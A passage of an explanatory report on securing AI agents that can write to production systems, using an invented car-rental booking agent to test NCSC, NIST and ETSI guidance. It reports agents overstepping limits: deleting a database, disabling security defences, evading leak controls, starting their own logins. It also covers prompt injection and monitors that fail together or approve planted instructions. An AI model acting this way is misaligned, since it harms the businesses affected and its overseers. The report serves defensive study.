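The NCSC's post then lists eight practical steps, such as least privilege, temporary credentials and planning for incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* presents these steps as best practices that the ETSI standard defines. The NCSC's post doesn't attribute them to ETSI, so a company shouldn't claim to meet the standard just because it follows all eight.

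Agreement between these documents is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the ETSI standard builds on earlier guidelines from the NCSC and CISA. Both agencies also co-wrote the May guidance. If all three documents recommend the same control, the company shouldn't count them as three independent opinions.

#### The interim advice of August

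On 20 August the NCSC published more practical advice, after several incidents in which AI agents took unsanctioned or unintended actions. Formal guidance will eventually replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice is mainly for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy.

The NCSC warns against relying only on safeguards built into a model. If a failure would exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, it suggests adding controls such as classifiers or deterministic provers. Turner also reports, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, that the software may compress what the model has read so far during a long task. An important constraint can disappear as a result, so operators may need to repeat critical instructions. For the booking agent, this is another reason to keep the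 20-write limit in the database.

The advice includes a four-level scale for network restrictions, from unrestricted access to no external access and a locally hosted model. A similar scale for computing runs from no isolation to dedicated hardware. The booking agent can't reach the highest network level if it uses a model hosted by a supplier. Both scales measure isolation, so they can support claims about where the agent can connect. But a high level would not by itself make the bookings safe, because an agent with no internet access could still empty a database on the company's own network.

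Turner writes that agents should always operate in a sandbox, while Infosecurity Magazine mentions robust sandboxes for higher-risk deployments. Both accounts may be right if the NCSC wants some isolation for every agent and more where the risk is higher. The booking company should use the stronger isolation because its agent can write to production.

The NCSC also suggests running autonomous agents only during office hours at first, and extending their hours to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The booking agent works overnight too, when few people are available to notice a problem. The company could require a successful stop drill at night, with the real on-call lead, before the first overnight run.

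### NIST's overlays and draft profile

NIST SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls. A control overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology by selecting controls, changing them where necessary, adding guidance and setting values the catalogue leaves open. For the booking agent, an overlay might take a general control on access and specify how soon an agent's credentials must expire.

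In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of overlays for AI systems, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. In January 2026, it released an outline of an overlay for predictive AI, which covers uses such as screening job applications (NIST, 2026). In early December 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still described the agent overlays as proposed use cases and listed no draft of either. The project took that name in October, after an executive order of 29 September required US agencies to use the new term for AI. A company can prepare by using the existing SP 800-53 catalogue, but it can't yet comply with a NIST overlay for agents.

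The Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI, is closer to completion. NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. For each area, it gives considerations under the framework's six functions, from "govern" to "recover", and ranks each outcome's priority from 1 to 3. Securing AI systems is the area that matters most for the booking agent.

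Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) explains that the draft contains recommended considerations rather than requirements. Under "govern", for example, the draft recommends that teams understand which business outcomes depend on AI and be able to respond when an AI system makes an error. The booking company could turn this into a claim that clerks can handle return-date changes for a day without the agent, and test that claim by switching the agent off.

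NIST planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026, according to Collins (2025), *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment*, so a safety case that uses the Profile should record which version it uses. Although the Profile isn't binding, regulators and plaintiffs may use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care, according to Mondaq's legal commentary, *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. That gives the company a good reason to follow the Profile, but evidence that the company was careful doesn't establish how often the agent will lose a booking, which an owner may want to know.

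### Risk lists, threat models, certificates and software

The six agencies recommend using up-to-date lists of risks to plan for threats, and their further reading includes the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. OWASP is a project that publishes lists of common software security risks. The booking company can use a list like this to add entries to its hazard list, but not to show that the hazard list is complete, because a top ten omits lower-ranked risks.

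A threat model, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO, helps people look for threats in a particular system, but the result is only as good as their description of it. If the booking company's description left out a token like the one at PocketOS, the analysis would probably miss it too.

Companies can seek certification against the AIUC-1 standard. Before citing any certificate, the booking company should check which product and version it covers, when it expires, and whether the auditor tested the controls or only confirmed that they existed. A certificate for the supplier's agent wouldn't cover the permissions the booking company gave the agent.

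NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform is software, so it could provide a safeguard directly. The evidence would have to come from tests of the deploying company's own installation and settings. The safety case also needs to identify anyone who can turn off a check and explain how others would notice if they did.

### Extending old frameworks or writing new ones

The six agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks. They argue that AI systems are IT systems, with the same hardware, software and networks as any other, so proven principles such as least privilege still apply. NIST makes a similar argument for its overlays, since many organisations already use its control catalogue and have staff who know how to assess the controls. The deletion at PocketOS supports this view, because an overly broad token and backups stored with the data are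 old faults with well-known remedies.

ETSI (2026) argues that AI poses distinct cybersecurity risks, such as data poisoning (planting corrupt material in a model's training data), and needs defences suited to them. The six agencies concede that governance mechanisms designed for people don't always work for autonomous agents, and that the relevant standards are immature. They also warn that established lists, including OWASP's 2025 list for language models, may miss attacks unique to agents. A NIST report quoted by MeriTalk says that traditional incident response "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply it to AI.

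The strongest argument for new frameworks concerns agents that belong to different organisations. Reid and colleagues argue that governance which is sufficient inside one company isn't sufficient across several, because some failures arise between agents and no single company's controls can reach them. If a customer's AI assistant and the booking agent misunderstand each other, the company can restrict its own agent but can't inspect or stop the other one, however many internal controls it adds. The two sides would need shared rules, for instance on how an assistant proves that its user approved a change.

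Extending the existing frameworks seems sufficient for the booking agent's credentials, logs and backups. New work is more urgent for evidence about how the model behaves. The agencies write that current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use, and that such gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". This is a fair warning about any claim that the model will seldom make a mistake, but it is too pessimistic for the whole system, because an engineer can reliably test whether a database rejects a deletion.

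### Where the frameworks agree, and what they leave out

The table compares the security agencies' advice on agents with NIST's two projects:

| Framework | Permissions | Logs and monitoring | Response | Recovery | Proof of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agencies' guidance, May 2026 | Minimum access, separate identities, temporary credentials | Detailed logs that agents cannot write to | Tested procedures, with agents that stop and escalate when uncertain | Returning the agent to known-good behaviour, with no specific advice on data backups | Regular attempts to bypass safeguards, but no pass mark |
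| NCSC summary, May 2026 | Least privilege and temporary credentials | Watching for unusual behaviour | Plans for failure, misuse and loss of control | Empty | Empty |
| NCSC interim advice, August 2026, as reported | A unique identity, short-lived credentials, network access denied by default | Transcripts and sandbox logs, immutable where possible | An immediate halt, including network access and contact with the model | Empty | Regular checks of the configuration, but no pass mark |
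| NIST draft Cyber AI Profile, December 2025 | Considerations under "protect" | Considerations under "detect" | Considerations under "respond" | Considerations under "recover" | Priorities for each outcome, but no pass mark |
| NIST overlays for agents, proposed | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

The agencies' documents agree most closely on permissions and differ more on which tasks suit an agent. The May guidance limits agents to low-risk work, whereas the August advice recognises that some have access to production systems and tells organisations to match the controls to their tolerance for risk. The NCSC put its name to both. It may have changed its view, or written the second document for organisations that had already gone further than the first recommends.

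The six agencies would hold an agent's request to delete logs until a person approves it, while the NCSC, in its interim advice, prefers logs that nobody can change. The booking company should follow the NCSC, because a tired approver might allow a deletion, and an investigator may later need those entries.

In the May guidance, the agencies also suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. If the booking company used three copies of the same model, one misleading email might fool them all, so three approvals could give little more protection than one. The company would have to test the copies together and count how often they make the same mistake.

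None of the frameworks in the table includes a pass mark for effectiveness. That is understandable, since readers differ in how much loss they can tolerate, but the booking company therefore has to set its own. It already has one for the approval gate and recovery combined, which may fail together in no more than 1.7% of harmful attempts.

The recovery column is the other large gap. NIST's draft Profile has a place for recovery, and the October 2026 incident practices cover restarting an agent safely, but the agencies' advice on agents contains little about restoring data an agent has damaged. A company could follow all the advice and still have no usable copy of its bookings. The booking company therefore has to get its evidence from its own restore drills and from a test showing that the agent's credentials can't delete the backups.

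## Where autonomous action breaks the frameworks' assumptions

Most of the controls in these frameworks are older than AI agents. Engineers developed them for employees, who work slowly and have settled jobs, and for programs that do the same thing every time. The controls therefore rest on assumptions that nobody had much reason to question. Six of these assumptions matter for an agent with write access. If one of them is false, a company can implement every recommended control and still misjudge the risk.

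### An authenticated identity predicts behaviour

In their July 2026 agenda for AI security, Gekker and colleagues point out that current identity systems suit people with stable roles and fairly predictable patterns of access. An employee who logs in has a job, a manager and several years of habits, so security staff know roughly what to expect from her and can notice when she does something else.

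The booking agent passes the same kind of login check, but the check reveals much less about what the agent will do. Agents often work from skills, which are written descriptions of how to do a task. Pirch and colleagues explain that one skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and whatever else the agent has read. Two copies of the booking agent with equally valid certificates might therefore treat the same request differently if one has just read a hostile email. At PocketOS, the database was deleted even though Railway's system had correctly accepted a valid token.

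A defender of existing practice can answer that authentication only has to establish who is acting, because permissions limit what that actor can do. Gekker and colleagues build on that division by recommending ephemeral identities, each of which exists for one task and has only that task's permissions. But an identity that lasts 15 minutes has no history, so monitoring software has to compare the agent's actions with those from earlier tasks of the same kind.

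The safety case can use the agent's identity to support claims about what the agent can access and who is responsible for it. Claims about how the agent will behave need trial results, which apply only to the recorded model.

### People can list the permissions a task needs in advance

Least privilege works only if someone knows what a task requires. The needs of a payroll clerk or a script are easy to list, but an agent chooses its tools as it works. Pirch and colleagues describe assistants such as OpenClaw that can also install new skills from online marketplaces or modify their own code, so an accurate list of what the assistant can do may be out of date a day later.

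Suppose a customer of the invented car-rental company writes, "Same as last summer, please, but with a child seat." The agent needs to read last summer's booking and the depot's stock of child seats, and whoever set its permissions may not have thought of either. If the list of permissions is short, the agent fails at requests like this one, but a long list gives it access that it seldom needs.

The company can avoid this problem by choosing which tasks to automate. If 5% of the agent's 400 daily writes belong to tasks it doesn't automate, clerks have to handle 20 a day. The replay of past requests will show which permissions the common tasks need. For a general office assistant, though, no replay covers next month's requests. Gekker and colleagues treat this as unfinished work, and want someone to assess which existing tools for delegation and narrow permissions are good enough for agents,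 which need extending, and where agents need something new.

The booking agent's safety case should list its tasks, the permissions for each, and evidence that the system refuses everything else. It should also record each time staff add a task or permission, because these additions accumulate.

### The confused deputy

Even a complete list of permissions leaves open on whose behalf the agent is using them. The classic illustration is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, an account of events around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

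1. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes.
2. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there.
3. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory.
4. A user gave the compiler the name of the billing file. The compiler wrote its notes over the file, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

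The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when someone added the permission. In Hardy's phrase, the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both Tymshare and the user, but no way to specify which it was using. This was the original confused deputy, a program that someone else induces to misuse its own authority.

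The obvious remedies failed. Blocking the name of the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare let the compiler switch explicitly between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. The rules for opening a file grew to include fourteen "ands" and "ors", and each change either opened a security hole or broke a legitimate program.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the file that should receive the notes, instead of a file name. A user who can't write to the billing file can't supply a capability for it, so the trick no longer works.

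When a customer's email asks the booking agent to change someone else's booking, the agent is in the compiler's position because it can make a change that the customer can't. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from the security company Semgrep, warns that agents will create many more confused deputies and recommends capabilities as the remedy. With capabilities, each email at the invented company would reach the agent together with a token for the sender's own bookings, and the agent would have no other token while handling that email.

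The agent should have no other token, because an agent is easier to confuse than a compiler. The compiler's code fixed which file was for notes and which was for statistics. An agent has to work out from text which authority a request calls for, and all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested put trusted and untrusted text into one context. An agent with two tokens might use the company's token to satisfy a customer's request.

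*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines freedom from confused deputy attacks and relates it to information-flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input does not influence anything that should stay trustworthy. A booking agent can achieve this only in part, because a customer's email ought to influence her own booking. The company can confine that influence but can't remove it.

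The confused deputy also doesn't cover everything that can go wrong with an agent. The booking agent could use the right token on the right booking and still enter the wrong date. At PocketOS, nobody induced the agent to misuse the token it found.

### An authorised insider who improvises is an exception

Security engineers usually look for attackers, and safety engineers usually look for faults. An employee with valid access who does something drastic on her own initiative fits neither pattern well. Companies treat such cases as rare exceptions and rely on hiring checks and employees' fear of losing their jobs to keep them rare, but neither safeguard has an obvious equivalent for an agent.

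Gekker and colleagues cite research in which agents with harmless tasks met an obstacle and responded by exploiting vulnerabilities, disabling security defences or evading controls against data leaks. Nobody had told them to attack anything, but instructions to be creative, handle errors and make sure the task got done could be enough to prompt this behaviour. The research comes from Irregular, a company that sells AI security services and employs several of the agenda's authors. But incidents elsewhere also began when an agent met an obstacle. The PocketOS agent deleted the database after a credential mismatch, and Microsoft's agent started its own login after its token expired.

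The agenda also argues that agents combine the difficult features of insiders and outsiders, since they may have broad access as insiders do and can act at great scale as outsiders can. Traditional security tends to be designed for either many users with few permissions or a few trusted people with many. Three copies of one model that meet the same obstacle might well take the same bad shortcut on the same morning, which three clerks at the booking company are unlikely to do.

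Businesses have always had to delegate to people whose aims differ from their own, which economists call the principal-agent problem. According to Tomašev and colleagues, most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but a similar problem can arise if developers reward the wrong behaviour in training. Limits on access work whatever the reason for an action, so the old remedies still apply. But companies have no accepted figure for how often a deployed agent improvises.

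The booking company should therefore treat uninstructed action as an ordinary hazard and assume that the agent will eventually try anything its access permits. Its engineers can learn more by giving the agent obstacles during trials, such as an expired token or a locked booking, and recording whether it stops and asks for help or looks for another route.

### People can review at the speed of action

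Code review and two-person approval developed when people both made and checked changes, so reviewers could usually keep up. Management researchers use the term "span of control" for the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues argue that organisations need a similar figure for how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. The figure will vary with the task, and sensitive work calls for closer, more expensive supervision.

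Suppose a clerk at the booking company can review carefully for six hours a day and spends three minutes on each write. The clerk can then review 120 writes a day, which is enough for the production writes of 15 booking agents but less than a third of all the writes that one agent makes. If the company added a sixteenth agent and held every production write for review, the backlog would grow by eight a day. Approval fatigue would probably reduce the clerk's capacity further. Reid and colleagues list this kind of saturation among the failures of systems with many agents.

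However, the company controls how fast the agent may write, so it can restore the assumption by delaying writes. Gekker and colleagues also suggest letting an agent make tentative changes and rolling them back if the reviewer refuses. This would work for an internal note but is harder for a return date. If the agent tentatively shortens a rental, another customer may book the car for the freed days before the clerk reviews the change, and rolling it back would then take the car away from that customer. The company would have to keep the car unavailable for those days until the clerk approved the change.

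Formal verification can remove the need for some reviews. It is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property under all the conditions in the proof's model. If an engineer proved that the broker never changes two bookings in response to one request, clerks could stop checking for that. They would still have to check whether the new date was the one the customer wanted.

The safety case should make the reviewers' capacity a condition and give evidence of how many errors they catch at that workload. If the limit is 120 writes a day, any further writes wait until the next day.

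### Safeguards fail independently

Software engineers once hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and combining their outputs by vote. The method depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. In 1984, each version was run on the same million test cases.

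Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. They did so in 1,255, about ten times as many. Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. For instance, some forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero.

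Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* adds that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent when they must be extremely rare. The booking company's target is much less strict than the targets for life-critical software, so it can still measure how often its safeguards fail together.

#### When the agent and its monitor are both language models

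Different language models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with about 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A booking company that buys its monitor from a second supplier therefore gains some independence, but perhaps less than it expects. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that a monitor misses the agent's mistake.

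The same difficulty affects systems in which several models vote. In classical fault-tolerance theory, a system needs at least 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f faulty ones, so four machines can tolerate one fault if they fail independently. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a design proposal for such voting, treats it as unsafe to assume independence even for models from different families, since they may have learned from the same sources.

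A model is also a less reliable reviewer of work it has just produced. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions, either in a fresh conversation or in the one where the model had just produced them. In one coding test, a model's ratings distinguished a working piece of code from a faulty one about 99% of the time in a fresh conversation, but only 89% when it rated the code in the same response that produced it. In another setting, reviewing its own work made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference by itself.

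All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the size of the effect may have changed since. Still, the booking company can easily remove the bias that comes from self-review by giving each proposed write to a monitor in a new conversation. This doesn't help with problems that both copies of the model miss. Khullar and colleagues also found that monitors can appear more reliable on fixed examples than on actions they have just produced, so tests with fixed examples may overstate how well a self-monitoring agent works.

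Using different evidence helps, as does using different models. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that monitors which read the same evidence tended to fail together, and recommends separate sources of evidence and a rule engine, whose decisions can't be changed by persuasion. At the booking company, one check could use the customer's email and another the payment record.

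Correlated failures make a second safeguard less effective, but not useless. Knight and Leveson say that using several versions of a program may help less than the theory of independent failure predicts, but they don't rule out a benefit. Gekker and colleagues advise against relying on agents to review other agents as a primary safeguard, and prefer human review, limits enforced by hardware, or formal verification.

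As with the approval gate and recovery, the safety case should therefore rely on tests of the agent and its monitor together. The tests should include mistakes the agent has actually made, because errors engineers invent may be easier for the monitor to detect.

### Responsibility leads back to one principal

In most organisations, a manager who delegates a task still has to answer for the result. Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegation among AI agents needs the same structure. When a job is divided among agents, someone must also settle who has authority over each piece and who is accountable for its outcome.

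Suppose a customer's AI assistant asks the booking agent to extend her rental by a week, and the booking agent asks a payment company's agent to charge her card. The customer complains that she wanted one extra day. Every company's log may be accurate and show that its agent did what the previous one requested. The logs would help an investigator find the misunderstanding, but they wouldn't settle who owes the customer a refund.

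Tomašev and colleagues describe two problems of human hierarchies that may recur among agents. A more capable agent may overestimate another's abilities and give it a task that is too hard. An agent that receives a questionable request may also comply without objecting, as a junior pilot might hesitate to contradict a captain. Agents can also delegate to people. If the booking agent tells a depot worker to hand over a car, the worker may assume that a manager has already approved it.

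Responsibility is easy to assign inside one company. The booking company can make an employee answerable for each kind of write, including those that an agent passes on to another agent or to the depot. It can also accept responsibility towards customers for every change to its own database, whoever requested it, and recover the cost from other companies later, much as businesses already do with subcontractors. For expensive changes, it can ask the customer to confirm the details herself.

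This doesn't settle how the companies divide the loss. The booking company can agree terms in advance with its payment provider, but not with the unknown maker of a customer's assistant. Reid and colleagues conclude that no existing actor is responsible for some risks between organisations, and that there are some gaps neither individual companies nor voluntary groups can close. The safety case should name the employee accountable for each write and state where the company's responsibility ends, without assuming that somebody else has accepted the rest.

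### Do agents need new security principles?

Agents may not need new principles, even if all these difficulties are real. A legal commentary on Mondaq attributes the PocketOS deletion to four ordinary control failures, including an overly broad token and the lack of human approval. A careless employee or contractor could have done the same damage. According to the commentary, the remedies are decades old, and only the speed of the harm is new.

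The incidents so far mostly support this view. Ordinary precautions would probably have prevented or contained the deletions at PocketOS, in the Opus 5 case and on Grigorev's websites, and better checks on software releases might have kept the planted instruction out of Amazon Q. The attack on Hugging Face fits less well, since separate agents found a way to cooperate, but even there OpenAI's staff missed warnings. A company that has not yet restricted its access tokens and separated its backups should do both before it considers new principles.

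Most of the damage in these incidents occurred where a basic control was missing, so they are weaker evidence about what would go wrong at companies that already take these precautions. Human approval, one of the commentary's remedies, works only while reviewers can keep up.

Pirch and colleagues take a position in between, finding that established techniques from operating systems could fix many of the weaknesses in the agents they studied, but that some capabilities remain insecure by design. Gekker and colleagues go further and expect that access systems will need new building blocks for agents. Some of these researchers have a commercial interest in that conclusion, although independent reviewers checked the paper.

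Both sides would give the booking agent narrow permissions and keep its backups out of reach. They disagree mainly about what remains after that. For an agent with one job and 8 production writes a day, stricter engineering can restore most of what the six assumptions used to provide. An assistant with an open-ended job and access to a whole office would depend much more on the right-hand column below:

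| Assumption | What stricter engineering can restore | What still lacks accepted evidence or rules |
|---|---|---|
| An authenticated identity predicts behaviour | A known limit on what each identity can do | How the agent will behave within that limit, especially after a change of model |
| People can list permissions in advance | A list for each routine task, and refusal of everything else | A complete list for an open-ended job |
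| An improvising insider is an exception | Limits that work whatever the agent's reason for acting | How often deployed agents take uninstructed actions |
| People can review at the speed of action | A queue that holds writes until a reviewer is free | How many agents one person can reliably oversee |
| Safeguards fail independently | Different kinds of safeguard, which engineers test together | Independence between language models, or between any safeguards that must almost never fail together |
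| Responsibility leads back to one principal | A named employee who answers for each write inside the company | Who answers for a loss that several organisations' agents cause together |
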